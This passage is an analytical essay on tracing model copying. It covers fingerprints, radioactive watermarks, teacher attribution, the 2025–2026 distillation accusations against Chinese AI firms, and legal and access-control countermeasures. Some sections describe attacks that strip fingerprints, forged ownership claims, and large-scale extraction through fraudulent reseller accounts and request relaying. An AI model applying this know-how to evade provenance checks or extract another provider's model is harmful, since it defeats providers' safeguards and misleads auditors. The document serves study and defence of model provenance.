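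The bottom row is harder to interpret. Mistral-7B-v0.2 gave far more of the wrong answers than any fine-tuned version of v0.1, although Jin and colleagues say it wasn't fine-tuned from v0.1. They attribute this to similar data, design or training, and argue that only the original developer could make a model so similar. That is reasonable only if the developer keeps its data and methods secret. The 6% came from CodeLlama, which is reportedly based on Llama 2 but was trained on another 500 billion tokens. If so, enough further training can hide the fact that one model was derived from another.

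The customer-service company would have another problem because it built on a public base model. Strange questions that work on its fine-tuned model might work just as well on the base model, and therefore on any competitor's model legitimately built on it. The company would have to discard every question that also worked on the base model or on other models fine-tuned from it. An inserted fingerprint avoids this problem because the base model never had it.

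### Llama3-V and miqu-1-70b

In 2024, a model named Llama3-V turned out to be derived from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model that Llama3-V's makers hadn't credited. Shao and colleagues describe the makers as a group of students at Stanford. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) reports that members of the public compared the two models' behaviour, and that the makers eventually withdrew Llama3-V.

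In the other case, an anonymous user leaked a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face on 28 January 2024. The model came from the French company Mistral, which had given it privately to a small group of customers. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak. Jin and colleagues use the case to argue for methods that need no preparation, since an owner may have no chance to insert a fingerprint before a leak. But a company that gives a model to selected customers can put a different fingerprint in each copy. Testing the leaked model could then show whose copy it was, which comparing it with the original can't.

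In one case the makers withdrew their model, and in the other the owner recognised its own, so neither case was settled by a test. A disputed case would depend much more on the test's error rate and on whether the suspect model's host had tried to defeat the test.

### Evasion and false claims

Most tests of whether a fingerprint survives use ordinary fine-tuning by somebody who isn't trying to remove it. Nasery, Contente and colleagues instead assumed a host that wants to evade a fingerprinting scheme and knows how it works, but doesn't know its secret questions. They tested ten recent schemes, including Chain & Hash, ProFLingo and the method that inserted 24,576 fingerprints. Their attacks evaded almost every check for nine of the schemes and about two thirds of the checks for the tenth, while the models remained useful to ordinary customers.

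Because the attacks hide fingerprints, a suspect model that fails to give the secret answers may still contain the owner's weights. The attacks don't make a positive result less convincing, because they don't create fingerprints in unrelated models.

A dishonest owner could create a false positive, though. Every model gives some odd answers, so the owner could query a competitor's model until he had collected ten of them, then claim that he had trained those answers into his own model and that the competitor must have copied it. The answers would match perfectly because they came from the competitor's model.

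Chain & Hash makes this harder because the claimant can't choose the answers. It uses a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any text into a number that nobody can predict without calculating it. For each question, the claimant hashes that question together with all ten questions and the list of 256 phrases. The last part of the result determines which phrase is the answer. Changing a single letter anywhere changes all ten answers. The chance that all ten would match answers the model already gives is at most one in 256¹⁰, or about one in 10²⁴.

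The rule of two correct answers is much easier to satisfy. A false claimant could record a model's normal answers to ten questions and put their opening words on his list of phrases. For any one order of the list, the chance that at least two picks match the model's answers is about one in 1,500. He could shuffle the list and recalculate until two matched, which would take a computer less than a second. The hash therefore gives good protection only if the claimant has to match most of the answers or can't keep changing the list.

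Before releasing its model, an owner can commit to its questions and answer phrases so that it can't rearrange them later to match a competitor's model. It writes them in a file, adds some random characters, and publishes the file's hash with a date. The hash reveals nothing about the questions. In a dispute, the owner shows the file, and anybody can check that it produces the published hash. If the date is earlier than the competitor's model, the owner can't have taken the answers from that model.

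Dates also matter when several parties have added fingerprints. Suppose a base model's developer inserts one, the customer-service company fine-tunes the model and inserts another, and a thief steals the result. The thief's model contains both fingerprints, so the developer and the company can each truthfully claim that it was derived from their own. Russinovich and colleagues would settle the order by testing earlier versions, since the developer's original model contains only the developer's fingerprint.

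ProFLingo can support the claim that one model descends from another. When the original model's weights are public, however, it doesn't identify the owner, since anybody can download the weights and search for strange questions. The owner then needs separate proof that it made the original.

### When the suspect only learned from the answers

A rival that collected 50,000 support replies almost certainly wouldn't have asked any of the secret questions, so its model wouldn't have learned the secret answers. ProFLingo's questions depend on details of the original weights, so they are unlikely to work on a student model built on a different base model. The company therefore has to look for something the student would have learned from ordinary replies.

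Dataset inference, an early method developed for image classifiers, looks for traces of the owner's private training data in the suspect model. A classifier is usually more confident about examples it trained on than about new ones, and a copy trained on the original's answers can end up with some of that extra confidence. The owner compares the suspect's behaviour on the private training examples with its behaviour on similar examples that the owner never used for training. This works only if the suspect's maker didn't have the same data.

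An ordinary fingerprint, tested with secret questions, can sit in parts of a network that normal inputs rarely use, so a copier never encounters it. To make an entangled watermark, the owner instead trains the classifier to process the secret examples with the same internal features as ordinary ones. A copy that learns the ordinary task then tends to learn the secret behaviour too. A language model writes long texts rather than choosing among a few answers as a classifier does, so its owner can hide a pattern in the words themselves.

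### What a model calls itself

A model can say that it is ChatGPT or Claude for innocent reasons, although people often take this as proof of copying. A developer can train on conversations that users posted online, as Gudibande and colleagues did, without querying the original. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) note in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that crowd workers hired to write training data sometimes use ChatGPT to do it. A false name can also come from the system prompt, and UltraMedical called itself an OpenAI product although its developers had built it on a Meta model.

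The value of a name as evidence depends on how often independent models also use it. Suppose that 30% of models distilled from ChatGPT output "I am ChatGPT", and so do 20% of models whose makers never queried it. If a suspect had a 10% chance of being distilled from ChatGPT, this output would raise the chance to only about 14%. The absence of the name proves even less, because a copier can delete every mention of it from the training data with a simple search.

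### Watermarks that pass to the student

A watermark is harder to delete than a name because it is spread over the whole text. In one common design, the software uses the last few tokens and a secret key to mark part of the vocabulary at random. It adds a small amount to the marked tokens' logits, which makes them slightly more likely, and marks a different set at the next position. Readers don't notice, but somebody with the key can count how many of a text's tokens are marked.

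Sander and colleagues asked whether a student model trained on watermarked text would also favour marked tokens. They call a watermark "radioactive" if it leaves a detectable trace in models trained on text that contains it.

The test works like counting heads in coin tosses. Suppose the software marks half the vocabulary at each position, so a model that never saw the watermark should choose marked tokens 50% of the time. The company collects 50,000 tokens from its rival's model, and 51% of them, or 25,500, are marked:

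z = (25,500 − 25,000) / √(50,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.5

An unrelated model would produce this result about four times in a million. With only 1,000 tokens, 51% would give a z-score of 0.6, which could easily happen by chance.

The calculation requires 50,000 independent tokens, but support agents repeat themselves. If "Thank you for contacting us" contains a marked token, it contains the same one every time. If the text were really 5,000 different pieces repeated ten times each, z would be only 1.4. Sander and colleagues therefore count each combination of a token and the tokens before it only once. They also ignore combinations that appear in the prompt, since the owner's prompts may contain watermarked text that the suspect repeats. Without these precautions, the average p-value for innocent models behind an API was below 10⁻³⁰, so the test would have wrongly flagged all of them. With the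 precautions, it was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

For their main experiment, the researchers used Llama-2-Chat-7B to generate 100,000 instruction-answer pairs, about 14 million tokens. They mixed watermarked and unmarked versions in different proportions and trained a Llama-1-7B student on each mixture. The table shows how little watermarked text was enough to detect that a student had been trained on it.

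| What the owner has | Full access to the suspect | Text from the suspect's API |
|---|---|---|
| A record of the answers the suspect's maker collected | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% watermarked | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% watermarked |
| No such record | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% watermarked | p below 10⁻⁵ with at least 10% watermarked |

A record of the model's outputs helps because the trace is strongest in the exact word sequences that the student model trained on. An owner with full access to the suspect can feed it watermarked text and check which token it would choose at every position. An owner with only API access has to prompt the suspect and analyse what it writes. In the researchers' test, this took about 10,000 queries, and they kept 600,000 of the 1.5 million tokens the student wrote.

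Several choices by the student's maker weaken the trace. In one comparison, training all the weights gave a p-value of about 10⁻³², while training a form of LoRA adapter gave 10⁻¹¹. In another experiment, further fine-tuning on text written by people raised the p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which weakened the trace but didn't remove it. A student trained on English showed a much weaker trace when it wrote in other languages. The trace also depends on how many preceding tokens the owner's watermark uses. A watermark based on one token left a very strong trace, while one based on four left almost none, because longer sequences rarely recur in the training data.

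*Watermark Basins* (2026) uses only API access and also tests its method on models that weren't derived from the teacher. It lists three things that weaken the method: rewriting the teacher's reasoning before training, further fine-tuning, and asking about subjects the student wasn't trained on. The company should therefore ask its rival's model about refunds, whereas an outsider tracing the base model would avoid that subject.

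In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and Robey (2026) try to leave a stronger trace in the student model for the same loss of quality. Ordinary watermarking marks tokens at random, whether or not a student would learn much from them. Xu and Robey use a stand-in for the unknown student to estimate which tokens would leave the clearest trace after training, and favour those. They report better detection than earlier methods on maths, conversation and programming, even when the student's architecture differed from the stand-in's.

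An owner can also train a watermark into the weights, so that anyone who steals them takes the watermark too. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) does this with mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The experiment assumes that a thief steals the weights, then tries to hide the theft by training a different model, the student, on the stolen model's output. A test detected the watermark in 79% to 81% of the student's texts. It wrongly flagged 1.3% to 1.4% of texts from students trained on models without a watermark.

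The company has to add a watermark before the copier collects the answers. Like other comparisons of behaviour, a watermark test can't show who collected them, and the rival may have found them online. Sander and colleagues note that the test also can't detect somebody who runs the company's model without training on its text.

### Tracing a teacher without a watermark

If the company never watermarked its replies, it can still compare the rival's writing with that of several possible teachers. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training GPT-2 students on text from five larger teachers: two Llama 3 models, Mistral, Mixtral and Gemma 2. Each teacher wrote summaries, reasoned answers to questions, and responses to general instructions.

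The obvious comparisons of wording and meaning barely beat guessing, with an average AUC of about 0.52. Checking which teacher assigned the highest probability to a student's text also failed. The researchers expected it to be the student's own teacher, but Gemma, for example, assigned much lower probability to its own student's summaries than other teachers did.

Grammatical patterns worked better. Wadhwa and colleagues labelled each word with its part of speech and looked for common sequences of four labels. "The full refund for" and "a valid receipt from" share no words, but both consist of an article, an adjective, a noun and a preposition. A student's output may share such patterns with its teacher's even when the words differ. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise the teachers by their 50 most common patterns and then tested it on the students.

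| Task | Grammar patterns | Sequences of one to four words |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 60% | 58% |
| Summaries of medical papers | 71% | 68% |
| Summaries of film reviews | 54% | 44% |
| Common-sense questions | 69% | 56% |
| Elementary science questions | 51% | 48% |
| Questions about quantities and relationships | 59% | 50% |
| General instructions | 55% | 56% |

Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for some tasks, so a gap of two or three points means little. Even in the best result, the method is wrong more than a quarter of the time. It also names a candidate when the true one is not among the candidates, as does the vote among classifiers for a base model. Wadhwa and colleagues say the practical value of this accuracy is unclear.

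*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* also uses only text. Its method, SCOUT, adjusts each similarity score to account for how similar texts from a reference group of models are. It doesn't name any candidate if the evidence doesn't clearly favor one.

Methods with access to probabilities have done much better. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect with an earlier version of itself. Like the reference model in the training-order test, the earlier version allows for text that is easy to predict. Suppose the suspect and its earlier version give these average log-probabilities per token to answers from two possible teachers:

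| Teacher | Suspect | Earlier version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | −2.0 | +0.8 |
| B | −0.9 | −1.1 | +0.2 |

The suspect model assigns a higher probability to B's answers than to A's, but the probability it assigns to A's answers has changed more since the earlier version. The method therefore identifies A as the source.

Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, trained 24 students on answers from three teachers and kept the 19 that improved. The method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. When it used only the student's probabilities, without the earlier version, it was right for 29% of one teacher's students and none of the other two teachers' students. The researchers claim that distillation took place at all only if the best candidate also beats the next one by a set margin on two separate sets of prompts.

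The researchers assume that the suspect learned from at most one of the candidate teachers, and did so in its last stage of training. Commercial models often don't meet these assumptions. When the researchers applied the method to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the makers of Qwen, the best match was DeepSeek-R1, but that could also happen if both models had learned from a third. The customer-service company could run the test on its rival only if the rival's API returned log-probabilities for text the company chose and an earlier version of the rival's model was available.

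Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, do without the earlier version by training two groups of models for comparison. One group learns from the teacher's reasoning, and the other learns only from reference answers. The auditor measures how well each group predicts the teacher's reasoning and compares the suspect with both. In a preliminary experiment with a Qwen teacher and Llama suspects, the test identified every distilled model at a significance level of 2%. But the second group may not have trained on any written reasoning, so the test might also flag a model that learned from a different teacher's reasoning. To rule that out, the auditor would need comparison models trained on reasoning from other teachers.

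## What do the distillation accusations of 2025 and 2026 establish?

In 2025 and 2026, American AI companies and the US government accused eight Chinese companies of training models on answers from Claude, GPT and other American models without permission. The published evidence consists mostly of descriptions of accounts and traffic, with little about the suspect models themselves. The accusations combine up to four claims:

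- somebody sent the queries;
- a particular company was behind them;
- that company trained a model on the answers;
- the training made the model noticeably better.

Evidence for one of these claims may do little to support the next. A company might send Claude millions of queries and use the answers only to grade its own model's work. Or it might train on Claude's answers without querying Claude, by buying records of other people's conversations.

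### The accusations in order

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, after DeepSeek's cheap R1 model succeeded, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives committee on competition with China, complaining of DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, Just Security reported. In the same month, Google described a 100,000-query attack on its Gemini models, according to Lawfare.

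Anthropic published much larger figures on 23 February. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

On 23 April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reported that a State Department cable named the same three companies that Anthropic had and asked diplomats to raise the matter abroad.

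In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Two longer documents followed in September. On the 8th, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which accused seven companies.

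| Date of claim | Accuser | Accused | Period covered | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Not reported | Not reported |
| 12 February 2026 | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Not reported | Not reported |
| 23 February 2026 | Anthropic | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million exchanges |
| | | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million |
| | | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million |
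| 8 September 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Zhipu | Since at least late 2024 | Billions of tokens in millions of exchanges |
| 10 September 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million exchanges |
| | | Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| | | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
| | | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
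| | | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| | | SenseTime, MiniMax | Not given | Not given |

The two September documents both name five of the same companies. Only the agencies name StepFun, and only Anthropic names Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies may have used records from Anthropic and other American companies, so the overlap may not be independent confirmation of the accusations.

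### Why the counts can't be added

The two counts for Alibaba add up to 180 million exchanges, but the periods they cover overlap between 1 May and 5 June. If the 28.8 million exchanges in the June accusation were spread evenly over its 45 days, about 23 million of them would fall in the overlap and be counted twice, leaving about 157 million separate exchanges.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, gives a total of 44.8 million exchanges for the February and June accusations. SCSP warns that the figures come from Anthropic, that nobody has independently verified them, and that they cover different periods.

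Not every exchange produces a training example. Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over 3 million exchanges during ten days in June, but Zhipu used most of them to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software. Coding agents raise the count too, since they may send dozens of requests to finish a single task.

Even a small number of queries can matter, since 1,000 well-chosen examples can be enough to train a reasoning model. Anthropic's count of DeepSeek's queries rose from 150,000 in the February accusation to 12.1 million in two weeks of July. DeepSeek may have sent more queries, Anthropic may have become better at detecting them, or both.

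### Who was behind the queries?

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the accused companies would have needed intermediaries. Resellers called "transfer stations" open many accounts outside China, often with false identities or stolen payment details, and pass customers' requests through them. The address on a request therefore usually belongs to the reseller.

In February, Anthropic said it had identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that saw the same activity. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent coordinated traffic, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans, and nearly half of its traffic moved to a new Claude model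 within 24 hours of the model's release.

Records that point to named employees are good evidence of who sent the queries. The sudden move to a new model is weaker evidence, because any large customer who wanted the best available model might do the same. Anthropic described all these records without publishing them, so outsiders have to rely on its judgment that the attributions deserve "high confidence".

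When companies share resellers, it is harder to tell which company sent which requests. One network in the February report ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. In September, Anthropic found that some of the accounts carrying Alibaba's traffic also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A mistake could assign exchanges to the wrong company without changing the total.

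The September case against MiniMax depends more on inference. Anthropic says MiniMax secretly owns a reseller that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Because the reseller doesn't offer even MiniMax's own models, Anthropic concludes that MiniMax set it up to collect conversations for training. But a reseller in China has an ordinary commercial reason to specialise in models that customers there can't buy directly.

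SenseTime, by contrast, got Claude conversations from data vendors, who had bought or collected them from services through which other people used Claude. Account records alone would point to those services and their users. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes such purchases as hard for providers to stop, because the conversations can come from legitimate accounts.

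OpenAI has since made a more cautious attribution. It disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The link doesn't establish that they acted on the company's behalf.

### Did the companies train on the answers?

Account records alone can't answer this, but Anthropic may have had more evidence, because some of the accused companies also used Claude to help with the training. According to Anthropic, SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and start and monitor training runs, and Zhipu used Claude to score and filter its training data. Requests like these can include code, file names and instructions that show where the answers go.

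Anthropic stated as fact that Alibaba used Claude's written reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but said only that Zhipu "likely" used Claude's outputs throughout its training process. It didn't publish the material behind either conclusion.

Reuters found independent evidence of training on American models' outputs. In November it reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, as The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reported. Three of the papers describe the practice openly:

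- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had GPT-4o mini translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
- In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored it, then trained smaller Qwen models on it.
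- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to train a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents.

These papers don't rely on an American company's claims. The second is direct evidence that Alibaba trained smaller Qwen models on OpenAI's outputs, but it doesn't involve Claude. The papers don't establish that the researchers used fraudulent accounts. Researchers elsewhere also publish work of this kind, including several of the distillation experiments described earlier.

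Tests of the accused models could add to this evidence, but Anthropic included none in either report. NIST, the US standards agency, evaluated DeepSeek's models for performance, cost, security and adoption, which doesn't reveal what those models were trained on. Rawat and colleagues did test Alibaba's QwQ-32B, but its closest match was DeepSeek-R1.

Anthropic is well placed to run such a test because it presumably still has many of the answers it sent to the suspect accounts. It could check whether a model with public weights predicts those answers better than answers Claude wrote for other customers. The fact that Claude's text is common on the internet would not easily explain such a difference. Both sets would have to cover the same kinds of task, and Anthropic would need to exclude conversations that resellers might have sold.

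### The dates in the US advisory

The advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI gives the most detail about which American models each Chinese company used, but one of its lists can't be correct as written. It names twelve models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but several of them didn't exist until later.

| Month | DeepSeek's releases | American models on the list |
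|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | V3 | |
| January 2025 | R1 | |
| February 2025 | | Claude 3.7 |
| March 2025 | Updated V3 | |
| May 2025 | Updated R1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| July 2025 | | Grok 4 |
| August 2025 | V3.1 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| September 2025 | V3.2, experimental version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| December 2025 | V3.2 | |

Later versions explain part of the problem. For example, DeepSeek could have used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to train the December version of V3.2. But it last updated R1 in May 2025, before either model came out. The stated period is also wrong, since it ends before either existed. The agencies may have merged lists from different periods, or used "R1 and V3" to mean all of DeepSeek's work.

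This error makes the list poor evidence about the original R1, which prompted OpenAI's first accusation, though DeepSeek may still have distilled American models. GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the model listed as "GPT-4 Mini" were available before R1's release. The list doesn't include o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that R1 most resembled.

The published accounts also disagree about Kimi K3. The agencies claim that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3, and The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* reports that the White House had already accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Two days after the advisory, Anthropic reported only one distillation case involving Fable or its more powerful Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it described was by Zhipu, which eventually gave up. Its account of Moonshot mainly concerned another Claude model, Opus.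 The agencies may have had other evidence, such as conversations bought from resellers.

Moonshot's list also includes gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI released the weights for anyone to download and use, so Moonshot wouldn't have needed a fraudulent account to collect the model's answers.

### When a service passes questions to Claude

Anthropic also accused Moonshot of forwarding its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as Kimi's. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected customers who used its models through coding tools such as OpenCode.

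Xiaomi, by contrast, allegedly answered its customers with its own MiMo models, then replayed their conversations to Claude to create training data. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi's customers received Claude's replies.

The content of the requests supports Anthropic's claim that they came from real customers. Someone apparently using Kimi uploaded surveillance footage from Chengdu and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. An engineer at a Chinese state-owned company uploaded internal code and working passwords. Moonshot would have had little reason to invent such requests.

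Anthropic doesn't explain how it knows what customers saw. It may have inferred this from the conversations, because a service normally sends the earlier replies back to the model with each new message. If customers responded to Claude's replies, Anthropic could have seen those responses.

Relaying can easily look like distillation. If Moonshot's service passed a customer's Kimi queries to Claude, the customer would see Claude's wording, refusals and mistakes in the replies, and might conclude that Moonshot had trained Kimi on Claude's answers.

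An investigator can distinguish a service that relays queries to Claude from one whose model was trained on Claude's outputs by downloading the model's public weights and running them on another machine. If the service sounds like Claude but the downloaded model doesn't, the service may be relaying queries, though it may also be using a newer version of the model or different hidden instructions. If the downloaded model sounds like Claude too, training is a more likely explanation.

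The investigator could also miss relaying by testing the wrong part of the service. If DeepSeek relayed requests only from certain users of coding tools, testing its ordinary chat page would reveal nothing. Relaying can also make the company's own model seem better than it is. 林 (2026) points out in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that judging how far a company depends on Claude requires knowing what share of its requests it forwards. Anthropic counted the requests that reached Claude, but it couldn't count those that Kimi answered on its own.

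### How much of the improvement came from copying?

Training on another model's reasoning can greatly improve a model, as DeepSeek showed when it trained smaller models on R1's output. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than the accused companies collected. These results make it plausible that the Chinese models improved in the same way. Measuring how much they gained would require comparing each model with a version trained without the American models' answers.

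The three US agencies go further and call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows how much effort a company put into collecting answers, but the company may have discarded many of them or gained little from the rest.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. At the $20 per million output tokens used earlier, 10 billion tokens would cost $200,000, or less than 4% of the published cost. But the data could have saved DeepSeek far more than that in research.

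Changes in the gap between American and Chinese models don't settle the question either. SCSP compares the best models from each country on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. These are approximate readings from its chart:

| Date | American lead, in points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 |
| January 2025 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 9 |

A later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158, a gap of five points.

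The agencies date the campaigns to late 2024 at the earliest, so most of the period before January 2025 preceded them. The American lead then grew during 2025, when the campaigns were supposedly under way. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and the lead might have grown more without distillation, but this pattern doesn't suggest that distillation alone determined the gap. SCSP recognises real Chinese engineering gains and cautions that benchmark scores can't separate them from the effects of copying.

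Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped narrow the gap between US and Chinese AI models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason, The Straits Times reported. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Restricting the companies' access to American models might have shown whether they had depended on those models, because slower progress afterwards would suggest that they had. Zhipu did miss the expected November release of GLM-5.5, but a US rule limiting Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres took effect on 19 November. VOA reported that one source had told Reuters the new restrictions could push the release into 2027. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown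 threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects its major releases to come 12 months or more apart, instead of about six, if it loses all access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that obstacles to distillation would sooner affect updates between major releases, which depend on post-training, while limits on computing would mainly affect the pre-training of new base models. If he is right, delays to updates would be better evidence of reliance on answers from American models than delays to a new base model.

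### Replies and criticism

Moonshot declined to comment on the relaying accusation, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi didn't respond to requests for comment outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Moonshot had told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation. Even if that is true, Moonshot could have queried Claude and trained on some of the answers.

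China's embassy in Washington called the April memo's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. After the September advisory, China's Commerce Ministry said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusations of industrial-scale distillation and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted to contain Chinese AI companies.

Chinese officials were less categorical in private. When US officials raised the matter at talks in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but was open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters. It made no concrete commitments. The government documents Reuters reviewed encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they don't tell companies to distil American models. They therefore don't show that the state directed the campaigns, and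 the US agencies claim only that the Chinese government was likely aware of them.

Other critics focus on fairness. Computer Weekly noted that many people accuse the American companies of training their own models on other people's work without permission. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that an American company, Thinking Machines, used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. These comparisons matter for deciding what the rules should be, but they have no bearing on whether the accused companies sent the queries.

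Anthropic also has an interest in the dispute. It sells the product it accuses the companies of copying, and it supports limits on chip exports to China. In February, it argued that the Chinese laboratories' progress depended in significant part on American models, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the limits had failed. These interests give others a reason to ask for the underlying records, particularly those supporting the claim that copying caused the progress.

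### What the law forbids

Distillation itself isn't illegal, so the legal dispute is about how companies got the models' answers and what terms they had agreed to. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission. A customer who breaks such terms can lose their account or face a claim for breach of contract.

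A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. A company that opens an account through an employee or agent may be bound by the provider's terms, but one that buys old conversations from a data vendor may never have accepted them. The provider might have a claim against whoever sold the conversations, if it can find them. Using stolen credit cards or API keys is a separate offence regardless of how the answers are used, but the provider would have to show that the company took part or knew.

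Trade-secret law may cover some of the material. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. It treats misrepresentation, but not reverse engineering, as an improper way to get such information. An ordinary answer is hard to call a secret when the provider sells it to anyone. Hidden reasoning is a stronger candidate because the provider tries to conceal it, and using a false identity to get it could count as misrepresentation. Copyright is less useful, since US law doesn't protect text written by a model without a human author.

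On 23 July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" if covert, industrial-scale distillation crossed into theft. American companies need a licence to export many products to a firm on the Entity List. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had neither listed a company for distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy on it. Zhou expected a mix of technical defences, procurement bans and other targeted restrictions, with Congress playing a part.

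The chip rule that took effect in November applies to companies headquartered in China whether or not anyone has accused them of distillation. A person told Reuters that, by then, some Chinese developers had asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of training data.

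## What can a provider do to limit copying, and at what cost?

Sanctions and lawsuits can punish a company that has already collected another model's answers. To stop the collection, a provider can restrict who gets an account, block suspicious queries, or change what its model's answers contain. All three measures also affect honest customers, who use the same API and often ask the same questions.

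### Limiting access

A provider can check its customers' identities and cap the number of answers each one gets. The trade publication AI News recommends stricter checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it describes as common weak points. Stricter checks may also turn away honest students and new companies with little paperwork.

*OML* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for a cap. It proposes a way to distribute a model while its owner still authorises each use, and proves that no such scheme is perfectly secure against someone with unlimited answers and computing power. With enough answers, a thief can train a copy whose error rate is at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. To prevent this, the owner has to keep the number of answers N below a limit:

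N < c (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here d measures the model's complexity and c is a constant. A provider that wants to prevent copies with a 10% error rate can therefore give about a quarter as many answers as one that wants to prevent only those with a 5% error rate. For a language model, d and c are hard to estimate, so the formula is better for comparisons like this than for setting an actual limit.

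Limiting the number of requests per account does little against a copier with thousands of accounts. The 5,380 accounts that Moonshot allegedly used to forward requests to Claude each sent fewer than six requests a day on average. A limit low enough to constrain the average account, about five requests a day, would make the service useless to most paying customers.

### Recognising a copier's queries

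A provider can detect small differences in behaviour by linking accounts. Suppose the customer-service company has a filter that flags 1% of ordinary questions and 2% of a thief's, and the thief sends 50 questions from each of 1,000 accounts. An honest account with 50 questions would get at least one flag 39% of the time, and one of the thief's accounts 64% of the time, so a flag is weak evidence about any single account. If shared payment details let the company link all 1,000 accounts, it would see about 1,000 flags in 50,000 questions, which is more than 22 standard deviations above the 500 expected from honest customers.

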